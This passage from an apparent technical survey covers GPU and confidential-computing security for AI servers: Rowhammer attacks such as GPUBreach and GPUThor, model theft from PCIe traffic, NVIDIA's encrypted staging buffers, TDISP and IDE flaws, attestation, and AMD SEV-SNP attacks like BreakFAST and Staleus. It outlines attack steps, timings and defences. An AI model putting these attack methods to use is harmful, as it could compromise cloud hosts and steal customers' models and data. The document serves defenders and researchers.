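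| Multi-Process Service (several programs run on one GPU at the same time) | Works | Works |
| Multi-Instance GPU (one GPU divided into separate parts) | Works | Unknown |
| GPU confidential computing | Works | Unknown |

The unified memory row follows the paper's text because the published table swaps that row's two entries. The unified memory requirement rules out some virtual GPU arrangements where unified memory is currently off, including those in which several virtual GPUs take turns on one card.

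### GPUThor and error correction

Error correction, which NVIDIA has recommended since July 2025, would have stopped GPUBreach but does not reliably stop GPUThor. Earlier attacks accessed the rows next to their target no more often than a set of decoy rows, which divert the memory chip's built-in defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues concentrated on the rows next to the target and accessed each of them up to 6.6 times as often.

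With error correction off, four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) produced between 73,000 and 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte. Finding a usable bit and corrupting the GPU's page tables took between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes in total. The 2025 hammering method took 21.9 hours to do the same on the A6000.

The researchers tested only the A6000 with error correction on, because the other three cards were in a cloud whose provider didn't let customers enable it. In four of the A6000's memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the error-correcting code detected but couldn't correct, and one that it wrongly treated as correctable. Of the 94, 26 were in a position an attacker could use, as was the one wrongly treated as correctable. The preparatory search took about four days, and the program then gained control of GPU memory in under two minutes.

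Whether the attacker then reaches the host depends on the IOMMU. If the IOMMU is off, the program can write directly to kernel memory and make itself root in less than a millisecond, within the roughly 10 milliseconds between a detected error and the end of the program. The change remains after the GPU stops. If the IOMMU translates addresses, the program has to go through the driver's message queue, which is impractical in 10 milliseconds. The attacker then needs an error that goes undetected, so that the GPU keeps running.

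| Error correction | IOMMU | How a GPU program reached root or the host's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or passthrough | GDDRHammer and GeForge wrote directly to host memory |
| Off | Translating | GPUBreach altered messages that the driver did not check |
| On | Off or passthrough | GPUThor used a detected error and wrote to host memory before the GPU stopped |
| On | Translating | GPUThor used the one undetected error, then the driver bugs from GPUBreach |

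The last row is based on a single error, which is not enough to estimate how common such errors are. The published flip counts imply that the A6000 has 384 banks, so the four banks searched hold about 1% of its memory. An attacker with enough time could search many more, although searching each bank takes about a day per data pattern. The A5000 may be more vulnerable. With error correction off, it had 306 of the 387 double flips found across the four cards, and both triple flips.

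News coverage has overstated the result. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports root access on all four cards with error correction enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000.

Even failed attempts can take a server out of service, because each uncorrectable error forces a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud server would be unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day if it had about one such error an hour and each repair took 0.3 hours. Their A6000 used up the spare rows in one bank within 18 hours and then reported a fault that qualifies the card for replacement. A dishonest owner could use this to get a new card under warranty.

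### Data-centre GPUs

Nobody has shown any of these attacks on a GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in large AI servers. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on one such card, the A30, and no bits flipped. They also found no flips on several GDDR6 cards, including the A10, the L4, the L40 and the Ada generation of workstation cards. The tests were short, covered only 1 GB of each card's memory, and used patterns developed for the vulnerable cards. Memory chips with a different built-in defence may need different patterns.

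It is not yet known whether the attack works on the A100, an older server GPU with HBM. The A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which limits the damage to other customers. Its error correction is about as strong as the A6000's, so Lin and colleagues argue that three flips close together would get past it too, but they did not produce such flips on an A100. The Next Web calls this an open question but also repeats a report that the attack can still work there, which is more than the evidence supports. The newer HBM3 adds error correction inside the memory chips, which hides isolated flips from an attacker, but enough flips at once could overwhelm it.

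The driver bugs, however, don't depend on the type of memory. The host part of GPUBreach worked on the L4 once the researchers had simulated the bit flip. A GPU firmware flaw that gave an attacker the same control would lead to the same unchecked messages. Owners of HBM cards therefore have good reason to want the driver fixed, even if Rowhammer never works on their cards.

### Checking what the device writes

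In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. It should copy the data to private memory and check it before use. A careful driver would handle each message in four steps:

1. Copy the message's fixed-size header into memory that the device can't reach.
2. Check every length, count and position in that copy against the driver's own limits.
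3. Copy the rest of the message, up to the length that passed the check.
4. Use only the private copy from then on.

The driver has to copy a value out of shared memory before checking it. If it checks the value in shared memory and later reads it there again, the device can change it between the two reads. Lin and colleagues cite DMARacer, a project that found this mistake in other drivers. The driver also has to check the length of the copy. NVIDIA's driver copied its messages to a private buffer, but an unchecked value set how much it copied.

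Copying the messages should take little time. At the speeds Markuze and colleagues measured, copying a 4 KB message takes about 0.3 microseconds, and these are control messages rather than model data. Copying everything a GPU writes would take much longer. Markettos and colleagues traced the transfers of a network card, a disk controller and a GPU, and found that the GPU's were spread over a broad area of memory in many small blocks.

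Finding every place that needs a check is difficult. The researchers found dozens by hand, and an attacker needs only one that the developers missed. Checks also can't detect a false but plausible value. For example, a hostile GPU can report that it has finished a job when it hasn't, which corrupts the customer's results but doesn't give the attacker control of the kernel.

### Protecting the GPU's memory

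Driver checks protect the host, but they don't stop an attacker from stealing another customer's model from GPU memory. Preventing that theft requires a defence on the GPU itself.

NVIDIA could change its driver to keep page tables in a separate region, away from any data that a user's program can hammer. This would make both GPUBreach and GPUThor much harder, because both depend on page tables being next to the attacker's own rows. Lin and colleagues mention a more indirect attack that could in theory still work, but GPU memory is slow enough to make it difficult.

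Disabling unified memory or small pages is a weaker option. Many programs rely on unified memory, and using only large pages could make access to it up to 256 times slower. Disabling small pages may also be less effective against GPUThor, which corrupts the entries for 2 MB pages when error correction is on.

Error correction is still worth enabling. On the A6000, it lengthened the attacker's preparation from less than a minute to about four days, and many attempts leave traces that an administrator can watch for, such as a sudden rise in corrected errors, unexpected resets or rows that the GPU has taken out of use. But the GPU doesn't take a row out of use after an error it fails to detect, and the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Ordinary users can also read the counter, so an attacker can use it to find out which attempts flipped a bit.

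Only new hardware can remove the underlying fault. Memory chips could count how often each row is accessed and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip. Stronger error correction could repair several flips at once, but it would take more memory and bandwidth. A GPU could also store a cryptographic check value with each page-table entry and reject any entry that doesn't match its value, which would stop these attacks without preventing the flips.

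In principle, the most effective protection available for the host combines address translation with a driver that checks its inputs. Translation closes the direct route to host memory, and the checks close the route through the driver. Together they would block all four routes in the table above, even if the attacker fully controls the GPU's memory. Owners can turn on translation themselves, but they depend on NVIDIA for the checks.

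### NVIDIA's response

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice from July. The researchers later published their attack code.

GPUThor was reported on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance in August. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the guidance for its members. NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with IOMMU isolation, and warns that error correction alone is not a complete defence. It advises owners to verify that the IOMMU actually restricts DMA, watch for memory errors and review who shares each GPU. It also recommends data-centre products where security matters most. That advice fits the test results so far, but the data-centre label is not a reliable guide to the type of memory, since the A10 and L4 are data-centre cards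 that use GDDR6.

According to OSG, a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem, and GPUThor is not listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The Next Web reported that the researchers planned to release the GPUThor code on 15 November 2026, so operators should assume that attackers can get it.

It is less clear whether NVIDIA has fixed the driver bugs behind GPUBreach. In May 2026 the company disclosed a flaw of the same general kind in its Windows and Linux drivers, which lets an attacker write outside a buffer and possibly gain higher privileges. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24193 (GCVE-0-2026-24193)* (2026) lists GeForce drivers before 580.159.03 in one release series and before 535.309.01 in another as affected. The driver that Lin and colleagues attacked is older than the fixed version, but the public description doesn't identify the faulty code or link it to GPUBreach.

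Administrators can find the right update for their cards through the NVIDIA bulletin for this flaw, which is linked from MITRE's *CVE-2026-24193*. They should install it, but there is no public evidence that it makes the driver check all the messages that GPUBreach could alter. Until NVIDIA confirms such a fix, it is safer to turn on both error correction and address translation, and to keep untrusted programs off GPUs with vulnerable memory.

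## Protecting the link when the host is not trusted

The host's software writes the IOMMU's tables, so the IOMMU can't protect a cloud customer from the operator. It also can't stop someone who taps the wires between the processor and a GPU. Protecting against either attacker requires encryption with keys that the host can't read.

### Stealing a model from the wires

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) shows that complete neural networks can be rebuilt from recorded PCIe traffic. In the paper's scenario, a company sells its model inside a finished product, such as a surveillance system, for a yearly licence fee. The buyer can't break the product's software protection but owns the machine, and so can fit a protocol analyser, a commercial debugging instrument, between the processor and the GPU.

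Zhu and colleagues recorded the traffic while the model classified a single image. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. The traffic also didn't include labels for the layer types, but each type uses its own GPU programs. The researchers had already recorded traffic from models they knew, so they could match the programs to layer types. They used each program's arguments to find the layer's dimensions and calculate how many weights to look for. For example, a fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights, plus 10 biases.

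The tests covered three image-recognition models on three NVIDIA desktop GPUs. Rebuilding a model took 5 to 17 minutes, and every copy had the same accuracy as its original on 10,000 test images. The copies lacked only some layers that have an effect only during training.

These were small models, the largest with 15 million parameters. The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and loading a 500 MB model produced slightly more than that because PCIe and the GPU add so much other data. At the same ratio, a language model with 8 billion one-byte parameters would produce more than 64 GB. Zhu and colleagues suggest buying a larger analyser or recording the model a few layers at a time, but they didn't test either. Prompts and answers cross the same link and take up little space, so a thief who wants only those needs far less storage.

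Disguising the commands sent to the GPU would make the attack harder but not prevent it, and moving some work to the CPU would slow the model down. Encryption is a better defense, but ordinary GPUs didn't support it until NVIDIA added it in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

### Encrypting into a staging buffer

NVIDIA's first design works with a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. Data passes through a staging buffer, which the host can read. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the process:

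1. The GPU starts, and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They do this by exchanging messages that don't reveal the secret to an eavesdropper. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds and directions of traffic.
3. The GPU blocks the host's access to a protected region that covers most of its memory, and to most of its control registers.
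4. The virtual machine checks a signed report on the GPU's identity and firmware. If the report passes, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.
5. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it in private memory and places the encrypted copy in the staging buffer.
6. The GPU's copy engine fetches this copy by DMA, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way in reverse.

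The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag to each message, and the receiver recalculates the tag. If someone has changed the message, the tags don't match and the receiver rejects it. Each side also counts the messages and includes the count in the calculation, so a message fails the check if an attacker sends it again.

The host still controls the IOMMU's tables and can point the GPU's request at a different page, but the GPU would then fetch data with the wrong authentication tag and report an error. The hijack therefore stops the job instead of feeding the GPU false data. Neither NVIDIA nor the processor makers try to prevent such stoppages, since an operator can always switch the server off.

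Gu and colleagues tested the third step by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register window from the host, four bytes at a time. Normally 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code, but in confidential mode only about 0.02% did (1,042 reads). NVIDIA hasn't published what those 1,042 registers do, and the researchers want the company to explain why they must stay readable. The GPU also restricts the server's management computer (the BMC) to basic health information.

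The longer a key is used, the more material an attacker has to work with. NVIDIA's software can replace keys during a job, but release notes from August 2025 listed this feature as unavailable on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and in Hopper's multi-GPU mode (NVIDIA, 2025). In the Hopper mode, the owner has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

### What the host can still see

The system has to encrypt several kinds of traffic separately, and much of the software is older than the confidential mode. Gu and colleagues instrumented NVIDIA's open-source drivers on a server with H100 GPUs and AMD processors and found six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

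| Route | What the system protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's system processor | Encrypts the commands and replies | Message headers, queue positions and the queue's location in memory |
| Small memory transfers through that processor | Encrypts the data | Whether a transfer was large or small, from its timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypts the reports | A counter that shows when a new fault has occurred |
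| Automatic movement of pages between host and GPU | Encrypts the working commands; signs the setup commands | The setup queue and its completion signals |
| Wiping of GPU memory | Signs the commands | The commands themselves and the signals that a wipe has finished |
| CUDA programs, including user data and models | Probably encrypts everything sensitive | Unknown, because NVIDIA's code is closed |

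The first route has the most serious weakness. The host can't read or forge a command, but it can see when the driver sends one, and it can often tell a long command's type from the number of pieces. The host can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip a command, repeat it or run it out of order. The message counters make some of this harder, but Gu and colleagues still count the weakness as a partial loss of integrity. They recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions too.

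To study the timing leak, the researchers measured 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of that time was spent sending the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that watches the queue can distinguish the two groups. The researchers suggest making every request take the same time or adding random delays. They didn't show that an attacker could recover a customer's data this way, and the leak seems minor compared with what Hermes took from an unencrypted link.

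The last route matters most to customers because it carries their weights and prompts. Gu and colleagues saw NVIDIA's CUDA library fetch the right keys and call encryption functions, but they couldn't follow the data through the closed-source code. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that everything leaving the virtual machine or the GPU is encrypted. That claim is too broad, since headers and signals on the other routes are exposed, but none of the findings contradicts it for user data.

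### Admitting the device to private memory

The second design removes the staging buffer and uses Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts PCIe packets in hardware with the same AES-GCM method. IDE protects data on the wires, but *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues) points out that its designers didn't have an untrusted hypervisor in mind. A hypervisor that holds the IDE keys could decrypt the traffic.

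TDISP, the standard for attaching a verified device to a confidential virtual machine, therefore takes the keys away from the host. It relies on a security manager that the host can't alter. AMD runs this manager on a separate coprocessor, while Intel and Arm run it in a protected mode of the main processor. The device has a security manager of its own. Williams, a Linux developer, describes how the host and the virtual machine divide the work, which proceeds roughly as follows:

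1. The host asks the processor's security manager to connect to the device.
2. The processor's manager checks the device's identity, and the two managers set up the IDE keys between them.
3. The host assigns the device to the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine locks the device's configuration so that the host can't change it unnoticed.
5. The virtual machine checks the device's certificates, its firmware measurements and a description of its memory windows.
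6. If everything matches, the virtual machine accepts the device, which enters the state that TDISP calls RUN.
7. The processor lets the device reach the virtual machine's private memory. The device's packets now carry a mark, the T-bit, that identifies them as trusted.

The IOMMU still translates these requests, but the host no longer has final control over them. On Intel processors, the security manager controls the translations to private memory. AMD's IOMMU also checks a table that records which devices a virtual machine has accepted. If a PCIe switch lies between the processor and the GPU, it has to pass the encrypted packets through.

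Direct access is faster and leaves less for the host to observe, because command queues can move into private memory along with the data. But the virtual machine has to trust the device more. A compromised GPU can reach only shared pages when transfers go through a staging buffer, but once the virtual machine accepts it under TDISP, it can reach any private page that the IOMMU maps for it. A GPU under an attacker's control, as in GPUBreach, would then be inside the customer's trust boundary.

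### ACAI, a design for Arm

ACAI applies the same idea to Arm's confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. Arm's hardware assigns every block of physical memory to one of four worlds and checks each access against that assignment, which keeps ordinary software out of realm memory. But the check doesn't distinguish one realm from another, so a device allowed into the realm world could also reach another customer's realm. The IOMMU, which Arm calls the SMMU, could keep the device out of other realms, but the untrusted hypervisor programs it.

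Sridhara and colleagues close this gap with five rules:

- Each device has an identity that nobody can forge, established by attestation.
- Each device belongs to exactly one realm, and only that realm can configure it.
- The device and its realm use the same translations from virtual-machine addresses to physical ones.
- No two addresses in a realm lead to the same physical page.
- No two devices can reach the same physical page in the protected region.

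Arm's trusted realm manager enforces the rules on both the processor's page tables and the SMMU's, and keeps the two consistent. Without the third rule, the hypervisor could map the same address to one page for the virtual machine and a different page for the device.

ACAI copies data once per transfer and needs no software encryption, whereas a staging buffer needs three copies and has software encrypt and decrypt the data on top of the hardware's own encryption. Compared with running unprotected, ACAI slows GPU programs by an estimated average of 43.5% and programs on reconfigurable chips by 12.1%. These estimates combine results from a simulator and an older Arm board, because the researchers had no processor with Arm's confidential mode. They show that the design is workable but give little indication of how fast a finished product would be.

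### Flaws in IDE

In December 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws in the standard. Four Intel employees found them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaws concern the order and ownership of packets and do not break the encryption. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) explains how each one arises.

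The first lets an attacker replay or reorder encrypted packets without the receiver noticing, so the receiver may use old data. The second involves the tags that match replies to requests. If a request times out and the sender reuses its tag, a late reply to the old request can pass as the reply to the new one. The third can occur when a device moves from one virtual machine to another. If the hardware doesn't clear pending writes before it changes the key, a write from the previous owner may take effect in the new owner's memory, which would be a DMA hijack over an encrypted link.

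AMD rates the severity of each flaw at 1.8 out of 10, because an attacker needs high privileges or physical access and the attack is difficult. That score makes sense for a company that runs its own servers, but it is less reassuring for a customer who uses IDE to protect against the operator, since the operator already has that access.

AMD and Intel confirmed that some of their products are affected. SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* names certain Xeon 6 chips and the EPYC 9005 series. The CERT Coordination Center lists NVIDIA as unaffected, but many other companies, including several large cloud providers, had not given their status when it published the notice. PCI-SIG, which maintains the PCIe standard, has issued a correction that manufacturers have to deliver as firmware or hardware updates. Operating systems may be unable to detect these errors, so customers should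 ask which firmware version contains the fix. Servers that use NVIDIA's staging buffers don't depend on IDE for encryption, so the flaws shouldn't expose their data.

### Which hardware supports which design

Customers can use staging buffers today, while TDISP support is still incomplete. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its 2026 container system list the tested combinations.

| Design | GPUs | Processors | Condition |
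|---|---|---|---|
| Staging buffer, one GPU per virtual machine | H100, H200, B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000 | AMD Milan and Genoa; Intel Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids | Every GPU in the server must be in confidential mode |
| Staging buffer, several GPUs | H100, H200 | The same | One virtual machine gets all the GPUs; NVLink traffic between them isn't encrypted |
| Staging buffer, several GPUs | B200, B300 | The same | One virtual machine gets all the GPUs; NVLink traffic is encrypted |
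| TDISP and IDE | Blackwell, according to NVIDIA | Processors with Intel TDX Connect or AMD SEV-TIO | Needs matching firmware, drivers and kernel |

A provider therefore can't split an eight-GPU server into two confidential machines with four GPUs each. It can rent out the GPUs individually or all together.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP in one place as an available alternative on Blackwell and in another as a future one. According to Gu and colleagues, it is not available in NVIDIA's driver series 590, whose release notes list only staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux also needs more work. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for link encryption and device authentication. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) divides the work into four phases: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, DMA to private memory, and full attestation. Kardashevskiy's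 AMD patches of February 2026 were for the second phase.

Intel's support was further behind. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), a patch series submitted in March, covers only link encryption. In May, kernel maintainers merged some groundwork from *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026) into a development branch. For Arm, the patch series *coco/TSM* lets a virtual machine lock, verify and accept a device, but its developers had posted it only for comment. A customer offered "TDISP support" should ask whether the GPU can access private memory or the server only encrypts the link.

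NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends encryption to a whole rack. It encrypts data on the fast links between its processors and GPUs, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises speeds close to those of an unencrypted system.

### What encryption costs a language model

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown on an H200 with Intel processors by running Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first in an ordinary virtual machine and then in a confidential one with a staging buffer.

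| Measurement | Lightest load | Heaviest load |
|---|---|---|
| Time between output tokens | 73.9% longer with one request at a time | 35.2% longer with 64 at a time |
| Time to the first token | 38.3% longer with 32 input tokens | 11.2% longer with 1,024 |

The reported throughput overhead is 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. If these were falls in throughput, single requests would take 2.7 times as long, which doesn't fit the times in the table. The percentages probably show how much faster the ordinary machine was, which would make the confidential machine's throughput about 39% lower with single requests and 26% lower with batches of 64. Part of this loss may come from the confidential virtual machine rather than the GPU's mode, because the test changed both together.

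The slowdown shrinks under heavier loads because little data crosses the link once the model's weights are loaded into GPU memory, where they stay. For each new token, the processor sends the GPU some commands and receives a few bytes per request. Encrypting and checking these small messages adds nearly the same delay for one request as for 64, so a larger batch spreads the delay over more tokens. Longer prompts also reduce the slowdown, since 1,024 tokens take up only about 4 KB on the link but give the GPU much more to compute.

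Suppose one step needs a time *c* for computing and *t* for transfers, one after the other, and encryption makes the transfers *k* times as long. The whole step then takes

(c + k × t) / (c + t)

times as long as before. With *k* = 10, a step that computes for 10 milliseconds and transfers for 0.1 becomes 9% slower. If transfers also take 10 milliseconds, the step takes 5.5 times as long. A model that fits in GPU memory resembles the first case. One that streams its weights from host memory for every token is closer to the second, though programs can hide some of the delay by computing and transferring at the same time.

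Traffic between servers can be slow too. NVIDIA listed GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode in August 2025, so the RNIC couldn't write our 128 MiB batch straight into the GPU. The batch would have to be copied from a shared network buffer into private memory, then into the GPU's staging buffer. At the copying speed used earlier, one processor core would need about 19 milliseconds for those two copies, before any encryption, while the batch crosses the network in 1.3 milliseconds. Several cores could share the work, but direct access under TDISP would avoid the copies.

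### What an attestation report proves

Both designs depend on attestation, in which the GPU signs a report about itself. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. Each time the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign the reports. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if the firmware changes.

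The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU must include in its report so that nobody can reuse an old report. The virtual machine then verifies a chain of five certificates leading back to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. Finally, it compares the report's measurements with the approved values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver version.

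A valid report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU signed it in response to this request, and that the measured firmware and settings match approved values. This catches counterfeit devices, altered firmware, and GPUs in developer mode, where performance counters that could leak information stay enabled.

The attestation report doesn't show that the approved hardware and firmware are free of flaws, so it would not have stopped GPUBreach. It also doesn't cover what happens after the GPU signs it, so NVIDIA recommends repeating attestation regularly. Customers also have to trust NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs the firmware and publishes the values the firmware must match.

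Usually only the virtual machine checks the accelerator. Sridhara and colleagues note that an accelerator can't verify that it is connected to a genuine confidential virtual machine, so the customer needs a separate report from the processor before sending any secrets. That report has limits, because attacks such as BreakFAST target the hardware that enforces the processor's protection. The GPU's encryption no longer helps if an attacker gets into the virtual machine, which holds the keys.

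Someone with legitimate access to the virtual machine may also read its data. Schambach and colleagues give the example of an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud programs, who can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. The reports for the processor and GPU remain valid when this happens. Their system therefore also measures the AI program, releases the decryption keys only to that program, and prevents administrators from dumping its memory. These additions caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine.

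A customer using many devices needs a valid report from each one and evidence that they are connected as expected. A session at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described how difficult it is to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and NVLink switches in a Vera Rubin rack as a single system. One unverified switch could read the traffic of every GPU connected to it, unless the GPUs encrypt it.

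## When the host can reprogram the hardware that checks transfers

To check a transfer, an IOMMU has to read tables in main memory, and its read requests travel through the processor chip. Anyone who controls the routes inside the chip can therefore interfere with the check without changing the tables. In 2026, a research group at ETH Zurich published four attacks of this kind on AMD servers running SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for confidential virtual machines. In each attack, the host's software changes how the chip handles memory requests.

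### Routes inside the chip

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips and connects them with a network called Infinity Fabric. Infinity Fabric has two parts, according to XCA, the group's website. The data fabric carries memory requests between processor cores, memory and devices. The control fabric holds the settings of every component, including the IOMMUs and memory controllers.

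The motherboard's firmware sets up many of the fabric's routes to memory and devices while the server starts, and the hypervisor can adjust some of them later. That was safe as long as both were trusted. SEV-SNP is designed for servers where neither is trusted, but AMD still allowed both to change parts of the fabric.

SEV-SNP relies instead on a security processor, a small Arm core on the same chip that runs firmware signed by AMD. The security processor fills in the table of page ownership, gives the IOMMU the table's address, and signs the attestation reports. Requests to the control fabric carry a privilege level from 0 (highest) to 7. The security processor has level 0, while the hypervisor and PCIe devices have level 7, so the hypervisor can't simply turn off the IOMMU's ownership checks.

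The IOMMU depends on the routing to read the ownership table. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde demonstrate this in *FABRICKED*. They changed the routes so that the IOMMU's requests for the table led nowhere, then had a network card write to memory. Instead of table entries, the IOMMU received only ones, which mean "forbidden", so it blocked the card. This failure was harmless, but the security processor's requests follow the same routes, and misdirecting those proved far more useful to an attacker.

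### BreakFAST

In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde use the security processor as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged one induces to misuse its authority. The hypervisor can ask the security processor for certain services, such as copying a page into or out of a virtual machine whose owner allows debugging. The attack misdirects such a copy:

1. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine of its own, with debugging allowed.
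2. It moves the address range of an on-chip component so that it overlaps a page of that machine's memory.
3. It asks the security processor to copy data into the page. The security processor's checks pass, because the address belongs to main memory and the page is in the right state.
4. The chip gives the component priority over main memory, so the data goes to the component with level 0 privilege.
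5. Two of these components together provide a movable 1 MB window onto the 4 GB control fabric. The hypervisor uses more misdirected copies to move the window to the IOMMU's settings and turn off the ownership checks.

The last step took an average of 133 milliseconds over 1,024 runs, and the attacker has to perform it only once each time the server starts. Afterwards, any DMA-capable device can access the memory of every confidential virtual machine on the server. Giersfeld and colleagues used a GeForce RTX 3080, a desktop GPU, running a short CUDA program that copies data between two buffers. The attack did not require a flaw in the GPU or altered GPU firmware.

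The stolen data is still encrypted, because the memory controller encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. To get around this, the attack targets a page where the security processor keeps the virtual machine's policy and measurement. The security processor encrypts this page too, but only the ownership checks prevent a device from overwriting it.

One bit of the policy determines whether the host may use the debugging service on that virtual machine. The GPU changed the encrypted block containing this bit, which made the block decrypt to random values. Each attempt therefore had a one in two chance of turning debugging on. After a failed attempt, the GPU restored the block and tried a different change. The chance of needing exactly *n* attempts is

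P(n) = 1 / 2ⁿ

which gives an average of two. Over 100,000 runs, the researchers measured an average of 2.04 attempts and 3.2 milliseconds. The longest run took 18 attempts and 25 milliseconds, and every run succeeded. With debugging on, the security processor will decrypt any page of the virtual machine for the hypervisor, or write to it.

The second attack forges attestation. The security processor measures a virtual machine once, at launch, and stores the result in the same encrypted page. Identical data at the same physical address always encrypts to the same value. The attacker can launch the customer's genuine image, have the GPU copy the encrypted measurement, and later paste it over the measurement of a tampered image whose page is at the same address. The security processor then signs a report stating that the tampered machine is genuine. The overwrite took 1.1 milliseconds on average,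 and the attack worked every time. The attacker doesn't have to finish before the customer requests a report, because the request passes through the hypervisor, which can delay it until the GPU is done.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor but not physical access or knowledge of the victim's software. Giersfeld and colleagues confirmed the attack on two AMD server processors, a Zen 4 model and a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. Their paper lists the Zen 4 model as an EPYC 9124, while XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) lists it as an EPYC 9334.

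The researchers blame three weaknesses, and the attack needs all of them:

- **Too much privilege.** The security processor uses level 0 even for routine copies that don't need it.
- **Movable components.** The hypervisor can place an on-chip component's address range over main memory, and the security processor doesn't notice.
- **Wrong priority.** The security processor marks its requests as meant for main memory, but the chip sends them to the component anyway.

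AMD could lower the privilege of routine copies, or make the chip enforce the mark. It could also lock the components' addresses, but the lock would have to take effect before any untrusted code runs, and the security processor would have to avoid treating the locked ranges as main memory. Giersfeld and colleagues couldn't test these remedies because only AMD can change the hardware and firmware.

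### Fabricked, Staleus and Mior

Fabricked discards the security processor's writes instead of redirecting them to another component. The attacker first installs motherboard firmware that never sends the security processor the request to lock the routes at the end of startup. While the security processor is filling in the ownership table, the hypervisor routes its writes to an address where no device responds. The setup appears to succeed, but the table still holds what the hypervisor put there earlier. The table also controls access to its own memory, so the hypervisor can give itself permission in advance to edit it later. The CPU can then do what the GPU did in BreakFAST, without any DMA. In 1,006 runs, Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts to turn on debugging. They could also forge attestation reports. A cloud provider can easily install its own firmware, but this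 may be harder for an intruder with only root access to the host.

*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) makes the security processor work with out-of-date memory, without changing the routes. The attack changes a setting on the bridge that connects the security processor to the rest of the chip, so that the security processor's requests ignore newer data in the CPU's caches. The hypervisor writes to a page, leaves the new data in a cache, and hands the page to the security processor. The security processor writes its own data to the page in main memory, but the cached data is later written back and overwrites it. Schlüter and Shinde used this to replace a policy page with a saved one that allows debugging. Unlike the bit-flipping in BreakFAST and Fabricked, this involves no guesswork. They could also discard a virtual machine's own writes. In one test, a program asked Linux for random numbers,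 as it would to create an encryption key, but its buffer still held the old contents afterward.

According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the attacker changes the routes so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls. This reverses the usual DMA hijack, because a request meant for memory reaches a device. The security processor's startup checks pass, but critical protections in the real memory remain uninitialised. Using only software, the hypervisor can then read and change confidential memory or forge valid attestation reports. Reading back a write to confirm that it arrived would not be enough to stop Mior, because a device can store data and return it, whereas Fabricked's discarded writes leave nothing to read back.

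An earlier attack by two of the same researchers, *RMPocalypse* (2025), exploited incomplete protection of the ownership table. A single write to the table was enough to break SEV-SNP. The attack affected all three processor generations that supported SEV-SNP at the time, Zen 3 to Zen 5.

### AMD's fixes and the settings nobody has checked

AMD acknowledged Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus and assigned them CVE identifiers.

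| Attack | Reported to AMD | Published | Identifier | Processors in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | 3 August 2025 | April 2026 | CVE-2025-54510 | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | May 2026 | CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | August 2026 | CVE-2025-54509 | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |

The April date for Fabricked comes from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Fabricked is missing from the Zen 3 and Zen 4 rows because the researchers had no suitable motherboard for testing it, so those processors may still be vulnerable. Staleus was tested on Zen 3, but changing what seemed to be the same setting had no effect.

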